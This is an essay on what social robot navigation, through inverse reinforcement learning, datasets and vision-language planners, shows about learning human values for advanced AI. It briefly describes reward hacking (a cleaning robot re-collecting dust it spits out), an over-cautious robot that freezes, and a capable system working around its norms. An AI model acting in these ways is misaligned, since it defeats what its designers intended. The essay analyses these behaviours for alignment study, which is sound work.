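# What robots moving through crowds can and cannot show about teaching human values to advanced AI

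## The comparison and how to judge it

Crowd navigation, which roboticists also call social navigation, is the movement of a robot among walking people. A robot that reaches the end of a corridor but makes everyone jump aside has navigated badly. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot by eight principles, including safety, comfort, politeness and legibility (onlookers can tell what the robot is about to do).

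Many of the rules a robot must follow in a crowd are unwritten. When a delivery robot and a pedestrian approach each other in a corridor, no posted rule settles which of them moves over, how early, or how much room to leave, but people notice when one of them gets it wrong. Chu (2017), in *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct*, lists the codes that most walkers follow: keep right, pass on the left, leave a respectable berth, hold a steady pace and be ready to weave. These are norms, meaning rules of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, written or not. Keeping right is also a convention, which people follow mainly because others do, and keeping left would work just as well. Leaving a berth is less arbitrary, since few people anywhere like strangers bumping into them.

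Robots can pick up such rules by watching people, and this looks like a small, testable version of a larger problem. Value learning means inferring what people want or approve of from their behavior, judgments or words, so that a machine can act on it. Some AI safety researchers have hoped to use it on advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or beyond expert human ability that act over long periods, including ones nobody has built yet. How much we can learn about that larger problem from a robot's success in the corridor depends on what the robot learns and why the learning works.

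### How a robot learns from walkers

Most such robots use a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behavior, and try to maximize the score. (A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Engineers build the score out of features, measurable properties of behavior such as the distance to the nearest person. Choosing the features is usually easier than deciding how much each should count, so engineers use inverse reinforcement learning, in which they collect demonstrations, or recorded examples of people doing the task well, and work backward to a reward function that would explain them.

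A toy case shows the reasoning. Suppose an engineer picks two features, the clearance left to an oncoming person and the length of the path, both in meters. The assumed reward is *w* × clearance − length, where the unknown weight *w* is the number of meters of extra walking that one meter of clearance is worth. A walker has three paths to choose from:

| Path | Clearance | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
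| Straight on | 0.3 | 10.0 | 0.3*w* − 10.0 |
| Modest detour | 1.0 | 10.4 | 1.0*w* − 10.4 |
| Wide detour | 1.5 | 11.2 | 1.5*w* − 11.2 |

Walkers take the modest detour. That beats going straight only if 0.7*w* is more than 0.4, so *w* must exceed about 0.57. It beats the wide detour only if 0.5*w* is less than 0.8, so *w* must be below 1.6. Observations in other corridors would narrow this range. The robot can then pick a value, say 1, and score paths in places where nobody gave a demonstration. It cannot learn to keep right from these data, however many walkers it watches, because its features don't include the side on which people pass. Real systems, such as the robot that Henrik Kretzschmar and colleagues trained at the University of Freiburg, use more features and allow for walkers who are only roughly consistent.

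A simpler method, behavior cloning, skips the reward function and copies what the demonstrator did in each situation. Researchers hope that inverse reinforcement learning needs fewer examples and carries over a little better to new situations. Both methods assume that the demonstrations already contain the behavior people want, an assumption Karnan (2024) spells out in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*.

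### Norms, narrow values and ambitious values

Values, unlike norms, are what people care about or would endorse on reflection, including where no settled norm exists. A machine might try to learn a few of these values or all of them.

In *What is narrow value learning?*, Rohin Shah (2019) defines the term as any method that produces the behavior people want in a limited domain, without guaranteeing it in novel circumstances. The simplest kind is imitation, which cannot perform better than the person it imitates. Learning from people's preferences between behaviors can do better, because a supervisor can often recognize a good performance that she could not give herself. Shah classes most work on inverse reinforcement learning as narrow, noting that the early algorithms aimed to match the features of a demonstration rather than exceed them. Narrowness comes in degrees, from very narrow systems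 that learn what food someone likes to barely narrow ones that learn a person's life goals and help to reach them.

Ambitious value learning, as described in Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), aims to capture everything people want in a utility function, a score over everything that might happen, learned from human behavior. The function must be good enough that a system maximizing it more capably than people can would make the world better than they could have. It must therefore score situations nobody has faced, for which people have not yet worked out any standards. Learning it also requires a theory of human error, because a learner that treats every choice as correct can at best reproduce what people do. To improve on their conduct, it must identify which choices were mistakes. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to observe how people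 act in simulated worlds with false memories, but still thought ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong goal.

A robot in a hospital corridor can raise all of these problems. "Do not cut between two people who are talking" is a norm. Narrow value learning covers how the porters on one ward want linen delivered and how they trade speed against quiet at night. Ambitious value learning covers whether the hospital should have robots in its corridors at all, and what its patients would think about that after long reflection. The crowd robot learns norms, using tools from narrow value learning. Shah did not count norm-following as narrow value learning, but thought it plausible that the same techniques would help.

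### The case for learning norms

Shah made the case for aiming at norms in another January 2019 essay in the same series. For now, Shah argued, an AI system does not have to do exactly what people want, as long as it does not go so wrong that they can no longer study AI and build better systems. Shah therefore argued that effort should go into teaching systems what *not* to do, because catastrophe happens when a system has not learned this, while ordinary AI research makes steady progress on teaching systems what to do.

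Norms are a large body of knowledge about what not to do. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things. Contracts rely on this knowledge too, so nobody has to tell a cleaner not to smash the vases on purpose. Shah thought norms were easier to learn than values because people already learn them, which proves that it can be done, whereas nobody can fully define their own values or be sure that they have a settled set. One reader of the essay added that a group has already agreed on its norms, so the machine need not combine the members' conflicting wishes.

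Researchers can also start at once, because they already know many norms and can check whether a system follows them. Shah's examples were domestic. A learner can infer from a clean carpet, for instance, that people there do not walk on it in muddy shoes. A corridor is an obvious place to run the same kind of check. If the approach worked, people would use norm-following systems as tools, stay in charge of the overall direction, and take their time working out what they value. Shah said that norm-following might be enough to avoid catastrophe and is probably easier than ambitious value learning. Shah explicitly did not claim that it is easier than corrigibility, the project of building systems that accept correction.

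One reader objected that a robot that respects the norm against entering a home uninvited may stand outside while someone inside needs rescue from a fire. Another imagined a system that follows human norms with superhuman skill. Society lets people say what they like and encourages them to be interesting, which among humans leads at worst to mild tedium or mild addiction. A far more capable speaker could follow the same norm and take over the listener's attention completely. Shah accepted this as a potential problem and saw it as part of a wider one, which is that powerful AI may change the world quickly and norms would then have to change just as quickly. Shah thought that if engineers never updated the norms, a system would very likely find the nearest way around them. Corridor experiments reveal little about this problem because the norms of walking change slowly and a robot gains almost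 nothing by evading them.

Shah's own main reservation was technical. Current AI methods are built around optimization, and following norms is not obviously an optimization problem. A reward function ranks every outcome and the system aims for the highest, whereas a norm only rules out some conduct. If the norm is to leave a meter of space, a robot that leaves two has not kept it any better. Engineers can build a penalty for breaking the norm into the reward, but a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it. Or they can treat the norm as a constraint that no amount of reward may override. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from a robotics laboratory at Tufts University, takes this second approach ("deontic" means having to do with duty and permission). It distinguishes systems whose behavior reflects the norms only implicitly from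 systems that learn an explicit representation of each norm, through instruction or observation. Explicit systems can cite the norm when someone wants an explanation. Such work partly addresses Shah's reservation, at least where the norms are few and clear enough to state.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, remarked that it had become common to say that AI must follow human norms, although many norms are largely invisible to the people who live by them. Gillian Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, goes further and rejects giving a machine a list of norms. A person who arrives in an unfamiliar community can work out what is acceptable there, largely by watching what people punish and which authorities they look to. Hadfield calls this general capacity normative competence and wants AI systems to have it. By that standard, a robot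 that has learned to keep right in one building has learned only one item on such a list. A better test would be to move it somewhere with different habits and see whether it detects the difference.

### How far anyone draws the comparison

Roboticists have adopted much of the vocabulary of AI safety. Karnan uses the term "value misalignment" for robots that don't behave as people intend, and introduces the problem with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The next example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for collecting dust, so it might spit the dust out and collect it again. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. In the more ordinary navigation examples, a robot tramples a flower bed because the shortest route crosses it, cuts through a group of people, or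 becomes so cautious that it stops moving.

Karnan and colleagues steered two robots by remote control around a university campus in Austin, Texas, and recorded 138 trajectories over 25 miles to teach robots to move in socially acceptable ways. A conventional planner with no social learning behaved acceptably in about 80% of the recorded scenarios. Social learning was therefore needed in only about a fifth of them, so a robot's smooth progress through a crowd may not be evidence that it has learned values. The thesis draws conclusions only about mobile robots, and its plans for future work are better simulators, off-road driving and the use of large pretrained models in robots.

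Other links between the two fields are just as partial. *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning* (Johnson and Kuipers, 2018) was presented at a conference on AI ethics. It describes a robot wheelchair that learns norms from pedestrians, but Johnson and Kuipers tested motion planning. Anca Dragan, a roboticist who sat on Karnan's doctoral committee, traces reinforcement learning from human feedback back to her students' work at Berkeley in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. This method trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Shah, one of those students, worked on how a robot could infer from a standing house of cards that somebody cares about it. The two fields therefore share methods and people, but that is weak evidence that a result in one will hold in the other. Dragan herself warns that learning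 objectives from people has not solved the problem.

The most explicit link comes from Slate's *Why You Can't Teach Human Values to Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which attacks the program of the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The article puts a simple right-of-way norm and the choice of whose life to put first in a car accident on a single scale from simple to fraught. This suggests that the two differ only in degree, but whether they do is in doubt.

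None of these papers presents success with pedestrians as proof of anything about advanced AI. The argument connecting the two is mostly implicit, so it has to be stated before anyone can judge it. The argument is that robots have learned to move acceptably among people by watching them, so advanced AI could learn human values in a similar way.

### A test for the analogy

This is an argument by analogy, from a familiar case (philosophers call it the source) to a less familiar one (the target). Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such arguments, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) show. Sameness of color among swans obeys the same logical rules as congruence among line segments, but the fact that swans of one color gather in groups is no reason to think congruent line segments do. A resemblance can even count against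 the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold works against life, so the ancient planet was more likely to support it.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The two cases, the source and the target, must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected to the further property we want to infer in the target. The analogy is also unacceptable if someone has shown that the target lacks something essential to the source. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. On Hesse's account, this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

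Paul Bartha loosened these conditions in 2010. The connection in the source need not be causal (in mathematics it may be a proof), and which differences are essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Bartha still required a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the property in question, and reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it.

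This test removes many easy objections to the comparison with the crowd robot. The robot has wheels and an advanced AI system may have no body, but nobody thinks the wheels explain the robot's learning. However, if the robot learns well because people flinch within a second of its mistakes, a system whose mistakes take years to show would lack what made the method work, even if its training closely resembled the robot's.

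A stronger conclusion also needs a stricter test. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran observes that analogies are weak arguments, typically used when people don't yet understand a subject well enough to make better ones. An analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation without showing that it is probable. The claim that learning from observed conduct is worth trying on advanced AI therefore needs much less support from the corridor than the claim that it will work.

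Five differences make up the usual case against the comparison, and each is a candidate for the feature that explains the robot's success:

- A crowd robot has few possible actions, mostly changes of speed and direction, while advanced AI could act in ways that nobody has listed.
- The robot's planning horizon, meaning how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions, is a matter of seconds, while advanced AI may pursue aims for months or years.
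- Bystanders can see almost at once whether the robot passed well, but people may be unable to tell whether an advanced system's work was good.
- Walkers in one place largely share the norms of walking, whereas people disagree about values.
- A clumsy pass usually does little harm and engineers can correct its cause, while one bad decision by advanced AI might be beyond repair.

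## What the robot can choose and how its choices are described

A robot in a crowd can speed up, slow down, stop or turn. Its path over the next few seconds is a curve across the floor, and a few measurements of that curve capture most of what the people nearby care about. Examining one robot in detail shows how much its success depends on those measurements.

*Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) describes a robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians how to get past people in a corridor. Many newer robots use large neural networks where the Freiburg group used formulas, but the older system is still a useful example because people chose and named every feature in it.

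### Inside the Freiburg wheelchair

The wheelchair plans for everyone at once. Each candidate plan is a joint path, made up of one smooth curve in the plane for the wheelchair and one for every person nearby. Five features score how they all move:

- *Time*: how long everyone takes to arrive, added together.
- *Acceleration*: the square of each walker's acceleration, added up along the way, so that sudden starts and swerves count heavily.
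- *Speed*: the square of each walker's speed, added up in the same way. This pulls against the time feature, since hurrying saves time.
- *Closeness to people*: one divided by the squared distance between each pair of walkers, added up over time. Halving the distance makes this four times as large.
- *Closeness to obstacles*: the same calculation for the nearest wall or object.

All five are costs, and each has a weight, written θ. Multiplying every feature of a joint path *x* by its weight and adding the results gives the total cost, θ·f(*x*). The model then turns costs into probabilities:

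p(*x*) ∝ exp(−θ·f(*x*))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the values are scaled so that the probabilities of all the paths add up to one. Each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7. In this model, people are therefore more likely to take lower-cost paths, but they don't always take the lowest-cost one.

The computer learns by adjusting the weights until the model's average features match those of real walkers. Suppose the cost of each of the three corridor paths in the earlier example is *a* × length − *b* × clearance, and that of ten walkers, one goes straight on, eight take the modest detour and one takes the wide detour. Their average path is 10.44 meters long, with 0.98 meters of clearance. If both weights start at 1, the model gives the three paths probabilities of about 30%, 40% and 30%. Its average path is 10.52 meters long with 0.94 meters of clearance,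 which is slightly too long and has slightly too little clearance. The computer raises both weights a little, recalculates the averages and repeats. It stops when both weights reach about 6.9, where the model's probabilities are 10%, 80% and 10%, matching the walkers' choices. The ratio of the weights is still 1, so a meter of clearance is still worth a meter of walking, but both weights are larger because of how consistently the walkers chose.

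The Freiburg system does the same with curves. Because there are infinitely many curves, the computer draws a random sample from the current model, averages its features and corrects the weights by the difference between the sample's averages and the walkers'. Other probability formulas could reproduce the walkers' averages, but the group chose the one with the highest entropy, which assumes nothing about the walkers beyond those averages.

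Some choices are discrete. A path that passes someone on the left cannot shift gradually into one that passes on the right without a collision. The system treats such alternatives as separate classes of path and scores the classes with a second formula of the same form, which uses three features: the side on which walkers pass each other, whether anyone cuts through a group, and the score of the best path in the class. The wheelchair can therefore learn to keep right, which the learner in the corridor example could not. The group feature helps only when another part of the system can identify who belongs together.

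While driving, the wheelchair plans 10 seconds ahead and updates its plan five times a second. It finds the most probable combination of paths for itself and the people around it, then follows its own path. It uses an ordinary route search for anything further away. Kretzschmar and colleagues kept the planning period short because computing time grows with the length of the trip and predictions about people become less certain further ahead. In one trial, the system predicted that an oncoming pedestrian would pass an obstacle on one side. The pedestrian insisted on the other side, so the wheelchair changed its plan and gave way.

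The two training datasets were small. One contained 81 joint paths, recorded over an hour as four people walked between numbered spots in a room of about 11 by 8 meters, reading and memorizing newspaper articles so that they would not think about their walking. The other contained 71 joint paths from 12 minutes of video at a hotel entrance. On both datasets, the model predicted people's movements more accurately than three older methods.

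The group also showed animated paths to ten judges and asked which were human. The judges labeled as human 79% of the real paths, 68% of the model's paths, and 35% of the paths from the social force model, a classic method that treats pedestrians as if forces pushed them toward goals and away from each other. Each percentage is based on about a hundred judgments. These results show that eight features were enough to produce walking that looks human on a screen. The judges had no way to assess whether the people beside the wheelchair liked how it moved.

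### How much was left for learning to do

As part of its case for learning, the Freiburg group compared its learned model with a conventional planner that assumed people would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. In ten simulated hallway encounters, the conventional planner had to stand still in 60% of the time steps when told to keep 0.8 meters from people. When the group reduced the margin to 0.2 meters, it passed people at 0.16 meters. The learned model never got stuck and kept at least 0.34 meters away on average. But people had to dodge one another in every encounter, and a planner that expects no dodging does worst in that situation.

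Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) made a larger test possible by releasing the Austin campus recordings, 8.7 hours of driving by four people, in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*. In *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) replayed these recordings to four geometric planners, which work from distances and obstacles and learn nothing from demonstrations. At each moment, they gave the planner a goal 10 meters ahead on the human driver's route and compared the planned path with the driven one. They measured the distance from each point on either path to the nearest point on the other, and took the largest of these distances as the gap between the paths.

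The best of the four was move_base, a standard planner included in a widely used robotics toolkit. It stayed within one meter of the human path in over 80% of the scenarios, although it was the only one that made no provision for people. The geometric planners strayed by more than three meters in roughly 5% of scenarios. Raj and colleagues inspected 50 of these scenarios and found that they often required reasoning about people. For instance, at a waiting line, the robot should approach carefully and expect people to make room.

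The test is too lenient to show that four-fifths of polite navigation needs no norms. Its one-meter tolerance is large for a corridor. In the earlier example, the path that passed someone at 0.3 meters and the one that left a full meter were only about 0.7 meters apart, so this test would count them as the same. It also ignores speed and timing, and it takes the goal from the human's own route, which may already lead around the trouble. The test can also be too harsh, since a path may differ from the driver's and still be polite. Karnan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two drivers apart on the same route, and it was right 74% of the time, which suggests that each had a recognizable style.

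People who met move_base in person were less impressed. Karnan and colleagues had 14 participants stand in a robot's way or walk toward it, then rate from 1 to 5 how considerate it had been. Move_base averaged 2.86, while a policy trained by behavior cloning on the recordings averaged 4.39. The gap in how safe people felt was slightly larger. Both encounters put the person directly in the robot's path, so the ratings don't cover the many ordinary moments when a geometric planner has few chances to make a mistake. The learned policy also received move_base's route as an input, so it was partly correcting a conventional plan.

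Learning had weaknesses of its own. When Raj and colleagues staged new encounters in a laboratory, the accuracy of their cloned policy fell sharply, while that of move_base did not change. They therefore built a hybrid. A classifier judges whether the geometric plan is likely to be close to what a human driver would do. If so, the robot follows that plan, and if not, it switches to a policy trained only on the scenarios where the geometric planner had failed. When the robot comes too near an obstacle, it returns to the geometric planner whatever the classifier's verdict. Participants then rated all three methods on a wheeled robot called Jackal and a legged one called Spot (higher is better):

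| Robot and encounter | Geometric | Cloned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Jackal, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid came first in four of the six encounters and close behind the geometric planner in the other two. The cloned policy alone beat the geometric planner in only three. On the Jackal, it sometimes failed to reach its goal, and the researchers sometimes had to step in to prevent a collision.

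Learning therefore made a real but limited contribution. Most of the robot's path came from avoiding collisions and taking short routes, both of which engineers had specified without any demonstrations. Learning improved the last meter of clearance and handled some of the rarer scenes. The analogy requires that the robot's good conduct come from learning from people, but much of it came from what the engineers specified. There is also no obvious counterpart to the geometric planner for an AI system that advises patients or runs a company. Obeying the law might be the closest, but nobody has measured how well such a system would behave if that were all it did.

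### When nobody can write the list

A feature missing from the Freiburg list effectively has a weight of zero, like the side of passing in the corridor example. The omission can also distort the other weights. Suppose walkers avoid a flower bed along a wall, and the learner has a feature for walls but none for flowers. It will give walls a weight that implies people dislike being near them. The predictions will look fine until the robot comes to a flower bed in the middle of an open square, where the wall feature can't predict that people will avoid it.

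A short list of features works in the corridor because a wheelchair affects other people almost entirely through where it is and when. Distances, speeds and sides of passing cover most of that, but the Freiburg group also needed a feature for group membership, which could not be determined from positions alone. When they later wanted the wheelchair to account for the direction its occupant preferred, they wrote another feature by hand that compared each path with the angle of the joystick. Adding features by hand is workable when engineers can see what is missing and only a few things could be missing.

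Suppose the hospital from the earlier example gives an AI system the job of discharging patients. It can reword a letter, phone a patient's daughter or hold a bed for another night. The features that matter might include whether the patient understood the instructions, whether the daughter can cope, and whether someone broke bad news within earshot of strangers. An experienced nurse could add to this list for a long time and still meet cases it didn't cover. Ambitious value learning is harder still, because some of the features that matter in unprecedented situations may be ones nobody has had reason to notice. Omitting features also becomes more dangerous as the system gets better at finding high-scoring actions.

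One response is to learn the features instead of specifying them by hand. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu et al., 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Its input is an overhead image of a room, the recent paths of a robot and a person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The network outputs a reward for every square of the floor, without anyone specifying that doorways matter or that waiting beside one is polite.

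The experiment was small, with 15 demonstrations, one simulated person, a narrow crossing in a 6-by-6-meter area, and five possible actions (moving in four directions or staying put). With so few examples, the researchers had to add by hand some of the structure they had hoped the network would find. They generated extra demonstrations from nearby starting points, marked where the robot should pause, and penalized rewards that changed sharply between neighboring squares. Without that penalty, the reward map filled with spurious peaks where a robot could get stuck. They still chose the inputs, too. The network could combine these in ways nobody had named, but a person's voice or age could not affect the reward because neither was in the data.

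### Concepts that came with the model

A stronger reply is that nobody needs to write the list any more. A vision-language model is a neural network trained on huge collections of images and text, which cover queues, funerals, guide dogs, quarrels and many other things that bear on how to behave. A robot that uses such a model starts with these concepts. If this holds for a robot in the corridor, it should hold even more for advanced AI, which developers also train on a vast range of human writing.

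Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao's June 2026 survey, *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, sorts the ways of connecting a vision-language model to a robot into five groups. The model may choose among candidate paths, score behavior, label a map, produce an intermediate plan such as a set of waypoints, or issue the movement commands itself. In one system that scores behavior, the model receives a camera image and an instruction and recommends a socially appropriate movement. The software turns this recommendation into a score and adds it to the usual scores for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles.

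The survey's general formula for the planner resembles the Freiburg one. It is a weighted sum of six terms: progress to the goal, obstacles, social conduct, agreement with the model's recommendation, legibility and natural movement. People named all six, but the recommendation term, unlike anything on the Freiburg list, can cover considerations that nobody specified in advance. If a funeral procession crosses the robot's path, for example, the model may advise waiting even though no engineer ever thought of funerals. The weights can also change with the situation. Designers therefore don't have to foresee every concept, but they depend on the model to notice the right one at the right moment. Cai and colleagues report that it sometimes fails to do so. Some systems use only the current camera frame and miss whatever is outside it, and a reward taken from a model can go wrong when the prompt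 leaves people's intentions vague.

Planners in dense crowds need to update about ten times a second, but a large vision-language model can take from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to respond. The survey therefore counts hybrids among the most practical designs. In a hybrid, a conventional planner steers using the model's latest advice without waiting for more.

Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, tested how well the models understand such scenes. They took 60 crowded moments from the Austin recordings and wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about them, covering where people were, how they were moving, and whether and how they and the robot were affecting one another. At least five people answered the questions for each scene. The score is the chance that an answer agrees with that of a randomly chosen respondent:

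| Who answered | All questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Best model (OpenAI's o4-mini) | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The best model did slightly better than an average respondent and slightly worse than a set of rules based on the pedestrians' positions. Much stronger models have since replaced all five that Munje and colleagues tested, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. The top row will stay relevant for longer because it depends on people's answers. Even the most popular answer matched only about three respondents in four, and no model can score higher than that on these questions. The benchmark also doesn't test the main claim for pretrained models, which is that they supply relations nobody thought of, because its questions cover relations the researchers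 had already thought of.

In *SocialNav*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a complete navigation system at Amap, the mapping unit of the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision-language model with three billion parameters interprets the scene, and a second network turns that interpretation into a path. In simulated parks, streets, offices and a campus not used in training, the system reached its goal in 86.1% of runs, compared with 47.8% for CityWalker, the best earlier system tested. A score for social compliance rose from 36.1 to 82.5. On a real four-legged robot, the system succeeded in 51 of 60 trials.

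The compliance score is only the share of the distance that the robot covers on ground where people are allowed to walk, such as sidewalks and crosswalks. A failed run scores zero, so much of the improvement comes from failing less often. Among successful runs, the shares work out to about 96% for SocialNav and 76% for CityWalker. The score doesn't reflect how closely the robot passes people, and a run with two collisions can still count as a success. The system learns to keep off places like flower beds partly because annotators outlined the walkable ground in 1.2 million images, following guidelines that explicitly exclude lawns, flower beds and traffic lanes. Before this training, the underlying vision-language model often marked grass and roadway as walkable.

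Guo and colleagues also trained versions of the system with some parts left out, which helps to separate having a concept from giving it weight. One part was a large body of material about scenes, made up of the outlined images, written reasoning from a bigger model, and general questions about pictures. Another was a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded keeping well clear of forbidden ground. The reward helped only when the system had already learned to interpret scenes. Adding it raised compliance from 78.2 to 82.5 in a system trained on the scene material, but lowered it from 69.8 to 68.1 in one trained without that material. The reward came from hand-written rules, and Guo and colleagues suggest that vision-language models might one day supply a richer one.

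The familiar objection that nobody can list everything people value is therefore weaker than it was in 2016. Designers can now draw on concepts they never wrote down, and the models that contain those concepts keep improving. But a concept affects behavior only if something gives it the right weight, and in these systems the weights still come from demonstrations, annotators and hand-written rewards. The weights have also become harder to check. An engineer could look at one number to see whether the Freiburg wheelchair gave any weight to splitting up groups. A network with three billion parameters has no such number, so the engineer has to infer the answer from how the robot behaves.

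## Inferring aims from short stretches of behavior

Even with a complete list of features, we would still need to find their weights. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates them from people's behavior, but people with quite different aims can behave identically over the period we observe.

### One path, three motives

A hospital porter who always leaves oncoming people a meter of room may find it unpleasant to be close to strangers, or she may think it rude to make other people slow down. She may also mind neither and only want to avoid a collision because people would blame her.

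As in the earlier corridor, the straight path is 10 meters long and passes 0.3 meters from someone, while the modest detour is 10.4 meters long and passes a meter away. Suppose that passing at 0.3 meters bothers the porter as much as walking an extra meter, whichever motive she has. For her, the straight path is then as bad as walking 11.0 meters and the detour as bad as walking 10.4, so she takes the detour. A year of recordings would not reveal her motive, because she would take the same path every time under any of the three.

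She now has two more options. She can use the loudspeaker to send the six people out of the corridor and then walk straight through. If she cares about delaying others, she also counts each of the six delays as an extra meter. Or she can put up a notice that makes everyone else responsible for collisions, and then pass at 0.3 meters.

| Option | Closeness is unpleasant | Slowing others is rude | Collisions bring blame |
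|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 0.3 meters | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Pass at 1 meter | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Empty the corridor | 10.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Put up the notice, pass at 0.3 meters | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

A porter who dislikes closeness would empty the corridor of people. One who fears blame would be equally happy with the loudspeaker or the notice, and one who cares about other people's time would keep taking the detour. The recordings cover only passing at 0.3 meters and passing at 1 meter, and a porter with any of these motives would make the same choice between those two.

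More varied observations would help. If the porter also keeps a meter away from someone sitting behind a glass partition, she can't be worried about collisions or delays, so she probably dislikes being close to people. But this observation requires a partition in the right place, and porters seldom get the chance to empty a corridor.

### What behavior leaves open

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), one of the first papers on the method, describes all the reward functions under which a given behavior is optimal. These always include one that scores every outcome zero, which is useless because it makes any behavior optimal. Ng and Russell therefore needed an extra rule for choosing among them, and looked for a reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

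The probability formula in the Freiburg wheelchair excludes the zero reward, because with every weight at zero it would predict that people choose paths at random. It does not exclude a subtler ambiguity called potential shaping. Suppose every place in a corridor has an arbitrary number, and the reward for each move is increased by the number of the place where it ends minus the number of the place where it starts. If the entrance and the exit are 0, the left side is 5 and the right side is 2, someone who goes by the left gains 5 on the way in and loses 5 on the way out, while someone who goes by the right gains 2 and loses 2. No route has become better or worse, so nobody's behavior changes, but anyone reading the new reward function would think that walkers like reaching the left side.

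*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats this ambiguity as a property of the model of behavior, so no estimation method can remove it using the expert's behavior alone. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, in a fixed environment with fixed starting conditions, behavior determines the reward except for potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations the expert never reaches. The loudspeaker and the notice are such situations.

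Researchers often add a convention that picks out a single reward, such as fixing the reward of one action in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this convention still yields one definite reward when the assumed model of behavior is wrong, but that reward may not be the person's own. Getting an exact number is therefore not evidence that the learner has found the person's motive.

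Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turned that idea into a test. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer to the question at hand. Formally, let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, let g(R) be what someone wants to compute from R, such as the best path, and let R* be the true reward. Every R with f(R) = f(R*) must then also have g(R) = g(R*). Potential shaping passes this test in every environment when the aim is to find the best behavior.

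Other ambiguities are harmless only in the environment where the data was collected. Suppose that stepping out of a doorway leads half the time into an empty corridor and half the time into someone's path, and that people behave as if stepping out carries an average penalty of 1. Their behavior can't show whether the penalty is 1 in both cases, or 2 when someone is there and 0 when nobody is. The difference doesn't matter in that building, but in a busier one, where someone is there nine times out of ten, the average penalty is 1 under the first reward and 1.8 under the second. If an outcome is impossible in the original building, the learned reward for it can be anything.

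Because behavior leaves the exact reward ambiguous, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which deals with agents who respond to one another, looks for a reward that leads to nearly the same strategic responses. Even that can be impossible for a learner that sees the players use only one fixed pair of strategies.

### Telling aims from mistakes

So far the porter has been good at getting what she wants. Real people make mistakes, and often repeat them. Suppose the recordings are full of people who walk straight on because they are reading their phones. By the arithmetic of the first corridor example, a learner would infer that they value a meter of clearance at less than 0.57 meters of walking, when they had not seen anyone coming. A formula that allows for random mistakes does not correct for this, because these mistakes all lower the estimated value of clearance.

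Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether behavior could ever distinguish a person's aims from their errors. They modeled a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions with all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the actions. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behavior, even if that planner simply ignores the reward. So without assumptions about the planner, behavior does not rule out any aim.

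Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward, and found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For example, the porter might want nothing and leave a meter of room mechanically, she might want exactly what she is doing at every moment, or she might hate whatever she does and always pick what she hates most. Each of these needs little more than a description of her behavior, which any explanation has to contain. A sensible account, in which she likes her space but gets careless when she is tired, takes a longer program.

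The sensible account has an opposite of about the same length, because reversing the signs of both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program. In this version, she wants to bump into people, but her planner works backward and always prevents it. A machine that accepted this version and then competently pursued her supposed wishes would steer her into everyone she met. More recordings, even from many different places, would not necessarily reveal the error.

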